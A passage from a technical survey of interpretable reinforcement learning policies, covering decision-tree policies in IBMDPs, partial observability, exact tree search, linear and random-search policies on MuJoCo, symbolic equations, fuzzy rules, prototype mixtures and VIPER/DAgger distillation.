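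Each run of tests followed by a real action is a path from the root of a tree to a leaf. Writing out the whole tree starts with giving the trained policy the full intervals and seeing what it chooses. If it chooses a real action, that action becomes a leaf. If it chooses a test, the test becomes a branching point, and the procedure repeats for each of the two narrower sets of intervals the test can produce. Any algorithm can train the policy, including one that uses a neural network, because the network is no longer needed once the tree is written out.

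Topin and colleagues make ζ a small penalty for each test, so the agent favours short paths. They also use a separate discount factor for tests, close to 1, so that testing hardly reduces the value of later rewards. One version of the construction allows multidimensional real-valued actions, but all three tasks in their experiments had discrete actions.

One of these tasks was a three-lane road 50 units long. The first lane gave 10% less reward per unit, and the other two had potholes. The best possible return was 50. Their best variant averaged 49.2, compared with 46.3 for VIPER. When they limited the depth of the tree, their method learned to stay in the slow, safe lane. VIPER still imitated a teacher that weaved between potholes, and its tree hit many of them.

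### The policy must not see the state

The wrapped task's state still includes s, so an agent that sees the whole state can skip the tests and choose real actions using any function of s, however complicated. The policy is a tree only if its choices depend on the intervals alone, so Topin and colleagues hide s from it.

Kohler and colleagues point out that this turns the task into a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent's observation, here the set of intervals, does not fully determine the state. *Limits of Actor-Critic Algorithms for Decision Tree Policies Learning in IBMDPs* (2023) had already treated the problem this way.

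A valid tree corresponds to a deterministic memoryless policy, one that always takes the same action for the same current observation. The best policy for a partially observable task normally uses memory of past observations, but a policy with memory could take different actions at the same set of intervals, so the extraction procedure would not give a single tree. A policy that chose actions at random would give a random tree.

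Littman proved in 1994 that finding the best deterministic memoryless policy is NP-hard, even with full knowledge of the transitions and rewards. With |A| actions and |O| observations, there are |A|^|O| such policies. In the small grid with one test for each coordinate, the agent has six actions. Each coordinate can be unknown, low or high, which makes nine observations and about 10 million policies. The original grid, with four states and four actions, has 256 policies.

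Grand-Clément, Goyal and colleagues (2021) show in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Resource Allocation with Application to Ventilator Triage* that with a single decision to make, finding the best tree policy is the same problem as finding the best classification tree, which is also NP-hard. Littman's proof alone left open whether tree policies are hard to optimize, because it covers partially observable tasks in general, and the ones that come from trees could have been easier.

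### Why the usual updates mislead

Unless P equals NP, NP-hardness rules out a fast method that always works, but it doesn't explain why training would fail on a problem with only four cells. A more specific reason is the way common algorithms learn.

Q-learning estimates the long-run value of each action at each observation. After every step, it moves the estimate towards the reward just received plus γ times the highest estimate at the next observation. This temporal-difference update assumes that the next observation contains everything relevant to predicting the future.

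In the wrapped grid, every real action resets the intervals, so the next observation is always blank, with both coordinates unknown. From the bottom left cell, moving right reaches the goal and moving left hits a wall. Both moves earn 0 and lead to the blank observation, so they have the same target, and the update does not favor the good move over the useless one.

The same update also discourages testing. Suppose the agent is already at the goal in a share p of its visits to the blank observation, whatever it does next. Let V be the estimated value of that observation. If tests use the same discount factor as real actions, the two options have these values:

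```
act at once:           p + γV
test once, then act:   ζ + γ(p + γV)
```

V equals the larger of the two. Solving the equations shows that acting at once has the higher value whenever p is greater than ζ. The agent never leaves the goal cell once it gets there, so p is close to 1 in long episodes. Q-learning will therefore avoid the test for nearly every ζ below 1.

Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994), in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, define the value of an observation as the average value of the hidden states that can produce it, weighted by how often the agent is in each one. Changing the policy changes these weights as well as the values of the states. They prove that Q-learning with a fixed exploration policy converges to estimates that depend on how the agent explored and are generally not the true values.

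Topin and colleagues had noticed the problem with the blank observation. They fixed it with a second value estimate that uses the full state during training and supplies the targets, while the policy still receives only the intervals. A move into the goal then gets a higher target than a move into a wall. Researchers now call this approach asymmetric reinforcement learning.

The hidden states still conflict because no policy is best for all of them, so learning from one cell can undo what the agent learned in another. For ζ = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, if the agent is in the top right cell and has not tested anything, always going down has a value of 99, compared with only 74 for following the one-test tree. But always going down never reaches the goal from the bottom left cell.

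Policy gradient methods have a different difficulty. They adjust the probabilities of actions to increase the return, so they search among stochastic policies, and a stochastic memoryless policy can beat every deterministic one. Singh and colleagues give an example with two states that look the same. Action A is right in one and action B in the other. The right action earns R and leads to the other state, while the wrong one loses R and leaves the agent where it is. Always choosing A, or always B, wins at most once and then loses forever. Tossing a coin breaks even on average. (An agent that remembered its last action could alternate and win on every step after the first.)

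### The value of each tree on the small grid

Kohler and colleagues derived formulas for the return of the main candidate policies in the wrapped grid. The formulas discount every step, including tests, by 0.99. The table gives their values at ζ = 0.5, along with the return each policy would earn in the original grid, where tests take no time.

| Policy | Original grid | Wrapped grid, ζ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
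| Always go right (depth 0) | 49.8 | 49.8 |
| One test (depth 1) | 99.0 | 73.9 |
| One or two tests (unbalanced depth 2) | 99.0 | 73.6 |
| Test forever | 0 | 50.0 |
| Go right or down by coin toss | 98 | 98 |

The depth-1 tree is the best deterministic policy here. A test takes up a step in which an agent at the goal could have earned 1, so even a test that earns 0.5 gives up some reward. If the reward for a test, ζ, is 0 or negative, testing gives up too much reward, and always going right is best. If ζ is 1 or more, testing forever is best. The depth-1 tree is best when ζ is between about 0.02 and 0.98.

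In the wrapped grid, the coin toss gets far more reward than any tree because it reaches the goal quickly and uses no steps on tests. A policy gradient method that works perfectly should therefore move towards it. But obtaining a tree requires replacing the coin toss with its more probable action, which gives a depth-0 tree with a value of 49.8.

### What training produced

Kohler and colleagues tested six algorithms on the wrapped grid: Q-learning, the similar Sarsa, a policy gradient method, and an asymmetric version of each. They trained each algorithm 100 times at each of 100 values of ζ between 0 and 1, for a total of 10,000 runs per algorithm. They extracted the tree from every trained policy.

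None of the six algorithms found the depth-1 tree often. They most often produced a depth-0 tree, which repeats one move forever. At ζ = 0.5, Q-learning produced such a tree in almost all of its 100 runs. The asymmetric versions of Q-learning and Sarsa found the depth-1 tree more often than the ordinary versions. With ζ above 1, where endless testing is optimal, all the algorithms reliably found the best policy.

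In a second experiment, they fixed ζ at 0.5 and varied the algorithms' settings, such as the learning rate and the amount of exploration. They tested Q-learning with 192 combinations of settings, running each combination ten times for a million steps. It found the optimal tree in about 3% of runs. When the policy could see the full state, Q-learning found an optimal policy about 50% of the time, both in the wrapped grid and in the original one.

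They also built a version of the task in which nothing important is hidden. The four cells become four data points, which the agent has to label red or green. After each label, the next point is random, whatever the agent did. The chance that a point with given intervals is red is just the share of red points within them. The agent's past behaviour doesn't affect that share, so the intervals work as an ordinary, fully observed state. In this version, Q-learning, Sarsa and the policy gradient method all consistently found the best tree.

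This result also shows that NP-hardness did not cause the algorithms to fail on the grid. Finding the best classification tree is NP-hard too, but this problem is tiny, with only four points and two possible tests.

### Is partial observation the cause?

Kohler and colleagues conclude that partial observation is the main obstacle. The argument from the update rule supports this conclusion, but their two comparisons do not fully isolate the cause, because some of the improvement in each may come from an easier problem. Giving the policy the full state also makes the tests unnecessary, so the agent has a simpler policy to learn. The labelling task removes the delayed consequences of actions as well as the hidden information.

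The 3% figure is an average over many settings, most of them poor. With the best settings, asymmetric Q-learning and asymmetric Sarsa each found the depth-1 tree in all ten runs, while the policy gradient method found it in four. So reinforcement learning can solve this task after enough tuning. But on a grid with four cells, tuning took 7.7 billion steps for each asymmetric algorithm (768 combinations of settings, with ten runs of a million steps each). The right settings may differ from task to task, so this adds to the design effort.

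The value of testing also depends on how much time tests take. If they took no time, which is nearly the case with the separate discount factor of Topin and colleagues, the depth-1 tree would be worth 99 + 100ζ. It would be the best tree for any penalty up to about 0.49 per test, and with a very small penalty it would also beat the coin toss. The grid experiments therefore make testing less attractive than the original construction does.

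A reproduction on CartPole suggests that the trouble goes beyond this detail. Kohler and colleagues used γ = 1, as they report the original experiment did, and without discounting the two treatments of time are the same. Topin and colleagues obtained average returns between 198.7 and 200 out of 200 with depth-2 trees. In the reproduction, the best settings averaged 139 with PPO, a policy gradient method, and 53 with DQN, a form of Q-learning that uses a neural network. A few runs gave good trees, with returns of up to 175, but the most frequent tree for each method repeated one action or one test forever and scored about 10. Imitation consistently produced good trees. The comparison with the original results is not exact, because Topin and colleagues did not describe how they enforced the depth limit and Kohler and colleagues had to try several methods.

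All of this evidence comes from small tasks with discrete actions, and the main experiments store one value per observation in a table. Larger tasks are unlikely to remove the difficulty, because every additional variable adds to what the policy cannot observe. Even a single threshold for each of HalfCheetah's 17 variables would give 3¹⁷ possible observations, or about 129 million. But no one has measured how much worse the problem becomes at that scale.

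Kohler and colleagues advise others to abandon this formulation for imitation or for trees whose structure is fixed in advance. Fixed-structure trees avoid the hidden-state problem because their tests are part of the policy rather than actions to be selected, so the tree receives the full state at every step. Gradient methods can adjust its thresholds after some smoothing. But the designer has to pick the depth and layout beforehand, and a poor choice makes the tree too weak or needlessly large.

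Better algorithms for memoryless policies might also help. *Learning Policies with External Memory* notes that Sarsa often performs very well in partially observable tasks when it passes each reward back over several earlier steps. Kohler and colleagues included this option in their search, but their best asymmetric settings did not use it. *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* (2025) develops a method for deterministic memoryless policies and reports that gradient methods are much less efficient on the problems it tests. This method has not yet been tried on trees.

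### Exact search when the model is known

If the transition probabilities are known, a solver can search for the best tree without learning from trial and error. Vos and Verwer's program does this with a variable x(s,a) for the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s, where later visits count for less because of discounting. In simplified form, it reads:

```
maximise     Σ x(s,a) · R(s,a)       over all states and actions

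subject to   Σₐ x(s,a)  =  p₀(s) + γ · Σ P(s | s′,a′) · x(s′,a′)
             x(s,a) = 0  unless the tree assigns action a to state s
```

The first constraint requires the agent to leave each state as often as it starts there or arrives from elsewhere. Further constraints ensure that the assignment of actions comes from a tree of the chosen size. Because the visit frequencies are also variables, the solver accounts for how a new leaf changes which states the agent reaches, something Q-learning on intervals gets wrong.

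The solver proved its depth-three tree optimal within two hours on seven of the 13 tasks, none of which had more than 533 states. On the largest task, tic-tac-toe against a random opponent, the program has 218,175 constraints. After two hours, the solver's tree for this task scored 0.43 on the scale from random to optimal play, while VIPER's tree scored 0.80. Exact search therefore guarantees the best tree only if it finishes, and imitation can be the better choice on larger problems.

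*SPOT* (Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues, 2025) divides the search into smaller steps, repeatedly computing the value of each state under the current tree and then finding the best tree given those values. The solver branches only on the structure of the tree, which makes each step much faster and allowed runs on problems with up to 7,958 states. The results over one hour were mixed. On a model of the FireWire communication protocol, the method scored −0.01 from a random start and 0.64 from a tree that Vos and Verwer's program had found in five minutes. That program alone reached 0.05 in an hour. On a task where a tiger chases an antelope, starting from the program's tree instead of at random lowered the score from 0.84 to 0.65.

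The faster method has a weaker guarantee. Each step finds the best tree for the current values, but these values change once the tree changes. Xiong and colleagues' proof that the process reaches the optimum covers only tasks where the representation gap is zero.

Grand-Clément and colleagues explain why step-by-step methods struggle to train decision trees. In an ordinary decision process, one can work backwards from the last decision and choose the best action for each state separately. But a tree must use the same action for every state in a leaf, and the best compromise depends on which of those states are common. That depends on where the agent starts and on its earlier decisions. The researchers proved that the best tree policy may have to depend on the starting distribution and even on the history. If the policy can use the history, it never needs to choose at random.

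They applied their method to deciding which COVID-19 patients should get a ventilator during a shortage. They built a model from the records of 807 patients in New York and computed a tree for each decision point, working backwards. The earlier decisions are still unknown when each tree is computed, so the algorithm weights all states equally, which makes it a heuristic with no guarantee of optimality. In simulations, the trees reduced excess deaths by up to 25% compared with the official New York guidelines and with first come, first served.

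All three methods need a complete table of transition probabilities, so they can't be used on HalfCheetah. Dividing each of its variables into just ten intervals would produce 10¹⁷ states, so researchers have to rely on imitation, gradients or some other search that uses only simulated experience.

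## Experiments with linear policies, equations and mixtures of simple controllers

A linear policy avoids the main obstacle to training trees because a slight change in one weight changes the actions only slightly, so training can improve the policy in small steps. By 2017, researchers had used multi-layer neural networks to teach simulated robots to run, and many believed that such difficult movements required these networks because linear policies were too weak.

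### Linear policies on the locomotion tasks

Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control*, tested this belief on six MuJoCo tasks with two simple kinds of policy. One was a linear map from the state to the torques. The other, a radial-basis (RBF) policy, computes a set of wave-shaped features and then applies a linear map to them:

```
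linear:   action    =  W·s + b

RBF:      featureᵢ  =  sin( (Pᵢ₁·s₁ + … + Pᵢₙ·sₙ)/ν + φᵢ )
          action    =  W·features + b
```

P and φ are random and fixed, ν sets the scale, and training adjusts only W and b. Rajeswaran and colleagues trained both kinds of policy with a natural policy gradient, which limits how much the policy's behaviour can change in one update. They compared the results with public scores for neural networks trained with TRPO, a similar method.

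A year later, in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) used random search to train linear policies on the same tasks. The last column of the table gives their best result from any run.

| Task | Network (TRPO) | Linear, gradient | RBF, gradient | Linear, random search (best run) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 131 | 366 | 365 | 365 |
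| Hopper | 3,668 | 3,651 | 3,810 | 3,909 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,800 | 4,149 | 6,620 | 6,722 |
| Walker2d | 5,594 | 5,234 | 5,867 | 11,389 |
| Ant | 5,007 | 4,607 | 4,816 | 5,146 |
| Humanoid | 6,482 | 6,440 | 6,849 | 11,600 |

With gradient training, the linear policies performed at most 14% worse than the networks, and the RBF policies beat the networks on five of the six tasks. But the RBF policies are not readable, because every feature mixes all the state variables with random weights. Their results show only that a policy can do well on these tasks without several trained layers.

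The standard tasks also cover a narrow range of states. Each episode starts with the robot close to its normal stride, and in several tasks it ends when the robot falls. Rajeswaran and colleagues found that a small push made their trained walker fall and it could not get up, and that the swimmer could not turn back once its heading had changed. They then built harder versions, in which the walker sometimes starts lying on the ground. A linear policy learned to get up and move forward, but with a less efficient gait. A policy with 500 wave features did best, followed by a neural network. A linear policy therefore seems to lose more return when it has to work in a wider range of states.

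### Random search over the weights

Mania and colleagues' method, Augmented Random Search, treats the simulator as a black box that takes a weight matrix M and outputs a return. For HalfCheetah, M has six rows and 17 columns.

```
start with all weights in M at 0, then repeat:

1. draw N random matrices δ₁, …, δ_N of the same shape as M
2. for each k, run one episode with weights M + νδₖ   (return rₖ⁺)
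               and one episode with weights M − νδₖ   (return rₖ⁻)
3. keep the b directions with the highest max(rₖ⁺, rₖ⁻)
4. M  ←  M + α/(b·σ) · Σ (rₖ⁺ − rₖ⁻)·δₖ      summed over those b directions
5. update the running mean and spread of every state variable
```

If adding δₖ gives a higher return than subtracting it, step 4 moves the weights in the direction of δₖ, by an amount proportional to the difference. Here α is the step size, ν is the size of the trial changes, and σ is the standard deviation of the returns used in the update. A tiny change can make a nearly successful Humanoid policy fall over, so the returns vary enormously. Without dividing by σ, the updates after 300 rounds would be a thousand times larger than at the start.

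The policy multiplies M by the normalised state, which is computed by subtracting each variable's mean and dividing by its spread. Without normalisation, the same change in a weight would affect the action much more for a variable that ranges from 90 to 100 than for one that ranges from −1 to 1. Mania and colleagues could not train a policy for the Humanoid task without this step. The finished policy is still linear, because normalisation only rescales the weights and adds a constant.

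The researchers also had to change the reward. Humanoid earns 5 points for each step it stays upright, so standing still for a full 1,000-step episode earns almost 5,000. Random search tended to get stuck on policies that stood still, so they removed this bonus during training and restored it for evaluation. The scores in the table include the bonus. If the robot stayed upright throughout, only about 1,440 of the gradient-trained linear policy's 6,440 points came from moving forward.

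The search took little enough computation to repeat 100 times per task with different random seeds. The median Humanoid run reached a return of 6,000 in 21 minutes on a machine with 48 processors. On each task except Walker2d, about 70% of runs produced a good policy; on Walker2d, about 20% did. Some of the slower Humanoid runs produced robots that hopped on one leg, walked backwards or moved in a swirl.

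Because of this spread, the published version of Mania and colleagues' work, *Simple random search of static linear policies is competitive for reinforcement learning* (2018), calls the usual assessment of performance on these tasks "optimistic". Most studies at the time used fewer than ten seeds and did not count tuning episodes when they reported how quickly a method learned. The criticism applies to the paper's own best-run figures as well as to the neural network results.

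### Which part of the cost is a training gap?

The best of many runs is the right kind of evidence for the representation gap, because one good linear policy proves that the class contains one, but it is a poor predictor of the next run. On HalfCheetah, the gradient method produced linear policies with a return of 4,149, while random search found one with a return of 6,722. Training therefore accounts for at least 2,573 points of the gradient-trained policies' shortfall from the optimal return. On Walker2d, the same comparison gives a training gap of at least 6,155 points, which is more than the gradient-trained policy's entire return.

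On HalfCheetah, linear policies scored well below a stronger neural baseline, and better training may not close the gap. Mania and colleagues compared their random search averages over three seeds with published curves for soft actor-critic (SAC), a newer way to train networks. After ten million steps, SAC scored about 11,500 on HalfCheetah and random search scored 5,024. Even the best linear policy from any run was 42% below SAC. Bad luck is an unlikely explanation, because random search depended less on the seed on HalfCheetah than on any other task. The consistent shortfall suggests a limit on what linear policies can represent, although all runs may share some weakness of the search. On Hopper and Walker2d, random search scored slightly higher than SAC.

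The linear-quadratic regulator allows a cleaner test because its best policy is linear, so restricting the policy to a linear one loses no performance. Mania and colleagues tested random search on an unstable example with three state variables, without giving it the dynamics. It found nearly optimal weights, but the usual engineering approach of estimating the dynamics and then solving for the weights needed orders of magnitude less data.

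The training gap can also reappear when linear policies learn to imitate demonstrations instead of maximising a given reward. *Adversarial Imitation Learning via Random Search* (2020) trained them this way and reports reasonable performance on several MuJoCo tasks, but not on Ant or Humanoid within a reasonable training time. Good linear policies exist for both robots, so the form of the policy is unlikely to be the main problem.

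### Can anyone read a linear map for Humanoid?

The linear policy for Humanoid has 5,916 weights. At ten seconds per multiplication, a person would need more than 16 hours to calculate a single action, so the policy fails Lipton's test of simulatability by a wide margin.

Each weight still measures the effect of one variable on one torque when the others stay the same. But a walking robot can't change one variable alone. When it leans forward, its height, joint angles and velocities change too, and the effects of large weights can cancel. To understand a weight, a reader also needs to know which variables change together.

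A reader could hardly tell from the matrix how the robot moves, either. Policies of the same form produced both the one-legged hop and the backward walk, and the gait depends on the physics of the body as much as on the weights. A person would learn more about such a policy by watching a simulation than by reading its weights.

Akrour, Tateo and Peters (2020), in *Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Interpretable Experts*, doubt that linear policies are readable in high dimensions, especially when few of the weights are zero. They give a medical treatment policy with two state variables as an example of a readable one. A sparse Humanoid policy that used five variables for each torque would have only 85 weights. Neither the gradient method nor random search pushes weights towards zero, so these experiments don't show how much return such a policy would lose.

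Linear policies therefore show that high return on the standard locomotion tasks does not require a complicated rule. They are weaker evidence about interpretability, which also requires a rule short enough for a person to understand. Researchers have searched for such rules in the form of equations.

### Sampling equations

Landajuela and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering Symbolic Policies with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use a neural network to write equations. The network is recurrent, which means that it produces a sequence one symbol at a time and takes earlier symbols into account. Any equation can become such a sequence if each operation comes before the quantities it applies to:

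```
equation:   F = 30·θ + 8·ω
sequence:   +   ×   30   θ   ×   8   ω
```

The network samples many equations, and each one controls the agent in the simulator. Training then uses only the highest-scoring equations, making their symbols more likely to be sampled again, because only the best equation matters in the end. The final policy does not include the network.

Searching for equations is much harder when a task has several action dimensions. If there were 1,000 plausible equations for each of HalfCheetah's six torques, there would be 10¹⁸ combinations. Landajuela and colleagues avoid this by starting with a trained neural policy that controls every dimension. They search for an equation for the first dimension while the network controls the others, fix that equation, and repeat for each remaining dimension until equations have replaced the whole network. With 1,000 candidates per torque,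 this takes 6,000 trials. Each candidate is scored by the return of the whole agent, so later equations can partly make up for the flaws of earlier ones. The method requires training a neural policy first, which adds to the design effort.

On eight benchmark environments, the equations beat seven deep reinforcement learning algorithms in average rank and average normalised return. This is strong evidence that short equations can compete with neural networks. However, averages favour methods that never fail badly, so a neural algorithm could have the highest score on some tasks and still have a worse average because it failed on others.

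Researchers still split the problem by action dimension. *Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) fits readable policies to neural controllers for mobile radio networks and gives the same reason, a combinatorial explosion in the joint search. Its method relies on the neural policy already having a separate output for each dimension. For a real-valued action, it fits one expression to the network's average output. All dimensions are fitted in parallel, and a separate module then corrects combinations of actions that break physical limits. Someone reading only the expressions would therefore not know what the controller does when that module makes a correction.

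### Equations and fuzzy rules from recorded data

Random search and equation sampling both need huge numbers of trial episodes, but an engineer in a factory or power plant may have only records of how an existing controller behaved. Hein, Limmer and Runkler (2020) worked under this restriction in *Interpretable Control by Reinforcement Learning*. From 10,000 recorded steps of a simulated cart and pole, they trained a small neural network to predict the next state and the reward. They then searched for policies that did well in this learned model and tested them on the cart-pole benchmark.

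The controllers took two readable forms, equations and sets of fuzzy rules. Genetic programming produced the equations by keeping the best candidates in a population and swapping parts between them. It returns the best equation found at each level of complexity, so the engineer can choose how much performance to give up for a shorter equation. Each fuzzy rule has a central state and a recommended force, and the controller averages the forces, giving more weight to rules whose centre is closer to the current state.

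The penalty in the table is the negative of the discounted return, averaged over many starting states. A controller that failed at the first step every time would have a penalty of about 32.

| Controller | Readable | Penalty in learned model | Penalty on benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy rules, tuned by particle swarm | yes | 1.82 | 2.69 |
| Equation, genetic programming | yes | 1.88 | 2.71 |
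| Fuzzy rules, genetic programming | yes | 1.81 | 2.80 |
| Linear-quadratic regulator | yes | 2.23 | 3.01 |
| Hand-tuned industrial (PID) controller | yes | 2.03 | 3.04 |
| Neural policy, tuned by particle swarm | no | 1.83 | 2.83 |
| Planning in the learned model | no | 1.25 | 4.20 |
| Neural Q-learning, best policy selected | no | 2.71 | 5.4 |

Planning, which searched for the best action sequence again at every step, had by far the lowest penalty in the learned model but one of the highest on the benchmark, because it had exploited the model's errors. The fuzzy rules and the neural policy scored almost the same in the model, and the fuzzy rules did slightly better on the benchmark. Policies with a restricted form may be less able to exploit a faulty model, but one four-variable task is weak evidence for a general rule.

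These scores are for the best policies of any complexity, but much smaller ones did nearly as well. Two fuzzy rules had a penalty of 2.72, and the following equation had 2.73:

```
F = 6.98·θ + 2·ω + x + 0.94·v
```

This is a linear policy, like the regulator's 38.8·θ + 10.1·ω + 2.8·x + 3.9·v. The ratio of the weight on lean (θ) to the weight on swing (ω) is similar in both, at 3.5 to 1 in the learned policy and 3.8 to 1 in the regulator. An engineer could check the learned equation against textbook control in a minute.

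Hein and colleagues repeated the exercise on a physical cart and pole built from cheap, noisy sensors. A person drove the cart with a game pad for about 17,000 steps to create the data. The sensors measured no velocities directly, so the policy could use the last ten readings of five quantities, 50 inputs in all. In the first attempt, genetic programming found an equation that balanced the pole:

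```
F = 25·θ(now) − θ(9 steps ago) / (0.65 + ω(8 steps ago))
              + x(7 steps ago) + v(1 step ago)
```

The hardware experiment is reported with only the equation and a video, not a score, so it can't be compared with a neural policy. The equation is short but hard to interpret, because nothing about the physics explains why the pole's lean nine steps ago should be divided by a number that depends on its swing eight steps ago. A reader can still spot a potential hazard, since the force grows without limit as that earlier ω, the change in angle per step, approaches −0.65. If the angles are in radians, the pole would have to swing 37 degrees in a single step to reach that value, which should not happen while it is balanced. For small ω, the fraction is roughly 1.5 times the old lean, so the controller is close to linear in practice.

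### Mixtures of prototype poses

Fuzzy rules for a robot with 28 state variables would be hard to read, because each centre would be a list of 28 numbers. Akrour and colleagues use almost the same kind of policy but choose every centre from states the robot has actually visited. The reader can then look at a picture of the robot in that pose. Each pose sᵢ comes with an action aᵢ and a weight cᵢ:

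```
closeness:   wᵢ  =  cᵢ · exp( −τ·‖s − sᵢ‖² )

action:      a   =  (w₁·a₁ + … + w_K·a_K) / (w₁ + … + w_K + 1)
```

The constant τ determines how quickly closeness fades with distance. The extra 1 in the denominator makes zero torque the default action when the state is far from every prototype. An operator can therefore also use a sum of weights near zero as a sign that the robot is in an unfamiliar state.

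Gradients can adjust the actions and weights but cannot pick a pose from a list, so the algorithm alternates between gradient updates and random swaps. The swaps replace little-used prototypes with recently visited states and favour spread-out sets. A limit on how much the policy can change per update stops a swap from ruining a working gait.

Akrour and colleagues tested policies with 10, 20 or 40 prototypes on four walking robots in PyBullet, a simulator whose robots are heavier and usually harder to control than MuJoCo's. They ran 25 trials per setting and compared the policies with networks trained by the gradient methods TRPO and PPO.

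- On Ant, ten prototypes were enough to walk consistently, and 40 clearly beat both networks. The ten-prototype policy has 378 parameters, against 6,544 for the network.
- On Hopper, 20 prototypes were competitive with the networks.
- On HalfCheetah, the policy needed 40 prototypes to edge past PPO and come close to TRPO.
- On Walker2D, no policy with up to 40 prototypes learned to walk. The robot only kept its balance, though its return was not far below the networks'.

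The comparison also included three easier tasks. With the largest number of prototypes, the mixtures beat PPO on five of the seven tasks and TRPO on two. With the smallest number, the mixtures were much easier to inspect but did worse than both PPO and TRPO on all seven.

Linear policies trained by TRPO did much worse than the mixtures on the PyBullet robots. This limits what one can conclude from the MuJoCo results, where linear policies kept up with networks. Part of the shortfall may again be due to the training method, since random search found much better linear policies than a gradient method did on MuJoCo.

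The cause of the Walker2D failure is also hard to identify. Akrour and colleagues doubt that the number of state variables caused it, because Ant has more of them and walks with ten prototypes. Some evidence suggests that their search misses good small policies. The Hopper policy relied mainly on three of its ten prototypes, and the HalfCheetah policy on four. When the researchers limited the policies to those numbers of prototypes from the start, none learned to walk.

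Each of the three Hopper prototypes covers a recognizable part of the movement. The first pushes off, the second turns the ankle so that the foot is parallel to the floor, and the third handles the landing. Akrour and colleagues identified these roles by placing the robot in each prototype's pose, applying that prototype's action for five steps, and watching the short animations alongside a plot of when each prototype was active. This is easier than reading the 28-number states, but it requires a simulator as well as the rule itself.

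They also measured how much return was lost by requiring the prototypes to be real poses, using a second version in which gradients could move the prototypes anywhere. On every robot, at least one of the two gradient methods achieved a higher return than the readable version when given extra encouragement to explore. But some of the learned poses had limbs passing through each other, and the animations no longer had any visible connection to the gait. Both versions used the same form of policy, so the form alone did not make it readable. Without the extra encouragement, one of the gradient methods had a higher average return on HalfCheetah than the readable version, even though none of its runs had learned a proper gait. As with the balancing Walker2D, return was a poor measure of whether the robot had learned the intended movement.

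### Humanoids and dogs in 2026

The neural networks that these readable policies matched are now old. *HumanoidBench*, a set of tasks for a simulated humanoid with hands, has 61 action dimensions. DMControl, another benchmark, includes a humanoid and a four-legged dog, with scores up to 1,000. *Iterative Gumbel Planning for Continuous Control* (2026) reports the following scores for its method and for TD-MPC2, an earlier planning method, after one million training steps. Each figure averages the best score from every training run, so it somewhat overstates performance.

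| Task | TD-MPC2 | Iterative Gumbel Planning |
|---|---|---|
| Dog, walk | 720 | 959 |
| Dog, trot | 500 | 943 |
| Dog, run | 229 | 613 |
| Humanoid, walk | 628 | 912 |
| Humanoid, run | 190 | 369 |

The newer method divides each action dimension into 31 values and lets the network choose a value for each dimension separately. This avoids the rapid growth in combinations that led Landajuela and colleagues to handle one equation at a time. The method then uses a learned model to search ahead from several complete actions and picks the best. A readable replacement for the policy network would explain only part of this agent, because the final choice comes from the search.

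Neural policies for humanoids also work outside simulation. In *FastDSAC*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained networks on tasks including 25 from *HumanoidBench*, and used the same method to train a controller in simulation for a physical Unitree G1 humanoid. With no further training of the controller, the robot walked under joystick control and withstood moderate pushes.

Both studies compare their neural methods only with other neural methods. The linear policies of Rajeswaran, Mania and their colleagues and the prototype mixtures of Akrour and colleagues were tested on older tasks, so their results do not show what a readable policy would score on the dog or on *HumanoidBench*. The size of the new tasks is also a problem, because a linear policy with 61 actions would have more than 21,000 weights even if it received only the 348 inputs of the older Humanoid.

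A readable policy would be useful on these tasks, because high return can come from behaviour that nobody intended. In a basketball task, the robot trained by Xue and colleagues learned to bounce the ball off its torso instead of catching it, which kept it stable and earned about 1,030 points. A robot trained with a competing method tried to use its hands, fell over and earned about 500.

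## Experiments with decision trees in continuous control

Small decision trees are easy to follow but hard to train, the opposite of large linear policies. Researchers have worked around this by training a tree to copy a trained network, by training a tree with soft splits and then making them hard, and by training a tree with hard splits directly. Apart from a few trees for HalfCheetah, their experiments use tasks with at most two continuous action dimensions.

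### Copying a trained network

The simplest form of distillation is behaviour cloning, in which the tree learns only from records of the network controlling the robot. CART, the usual fitting algorithm, builds the tree one test at a time, always picking the test that reduces the error most. When the tree controls the robot, its mistakes can lead to states that the records do not cover.

DAgger (short for dataset aggregation) lets the tree take control and labels every state it reaches with the network's action. VIPER adds a weighting step:

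```
start with no data, then repeat N times:

1. run the current policy (the network in round 1, then the latest tree)
2. label each visited state with the network's action, add it to the data
3. draw a training set from the data, picking state s with probability
   proportional to  V(s) − (lowest Q(s, a) over all actions a)
4. fit a new tree to the training set with CART

return the tree that did best in validation
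```

V(s) is the return from following the network from state s, and Q(s, a) is the return from taking action a in s and then following the network. The weight is therefore the return lost by taking the worst action in s. Without step 3, the algorithm is DAgger.

The choice of training states can matter more than the size of the tree. In *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control*, Paleja, Chen and colleagues (2023) distilled neural networks into decision trees for six continuous control tasks. They used both behavior cloning, which trains the tree on states the network visits, and DAgger, which adds states the tree itself visits. On five of the tasks, DAgger trees with 16 to 32 leaves beat cloned trees with 256 leaves by a wide margin. On a version of LunarLander with continuous thrust, where 200 points count as a successful landing, the DAgger tree averaged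 185 points and the cloned tree −286.

VIPER's weights help large trees. Bastani and colleagues needed a tree of 769 nodes for a perfect score on Atari Pong with the weights, and one of 7,967 nodes without them. The benefit seems to disappear in trees small enough to read. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) compared trees of depth five on tasks with discrete actions. The trees averaged 457 with the weights and 446 without them on CartPole, and −200 with the weights and −197 without them on LunarLander.

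### When the closest copy earns less

Bastani and colleagues prove with a small example that a closer imitation can be a far worse policy. In this version, the agent has 30 steps:

```
exit ← cell −9 ← cell −8 ← … ← start → … → cell 8 → cell 9 → exit
                    ↓                                  |
                reward 30                         reward 29.5
```

The network walks left for eight steps, turns down and earns a reward of 30. Suppose the student can only learn to go left everywhere or right everywhere. Going left matches the network in every cell but one, but it misses the turn and earns nothing. Going right differs from the network in every cell before the last, but it earns 29.5. A student that matches as many actions as possible therefore learns to go left.

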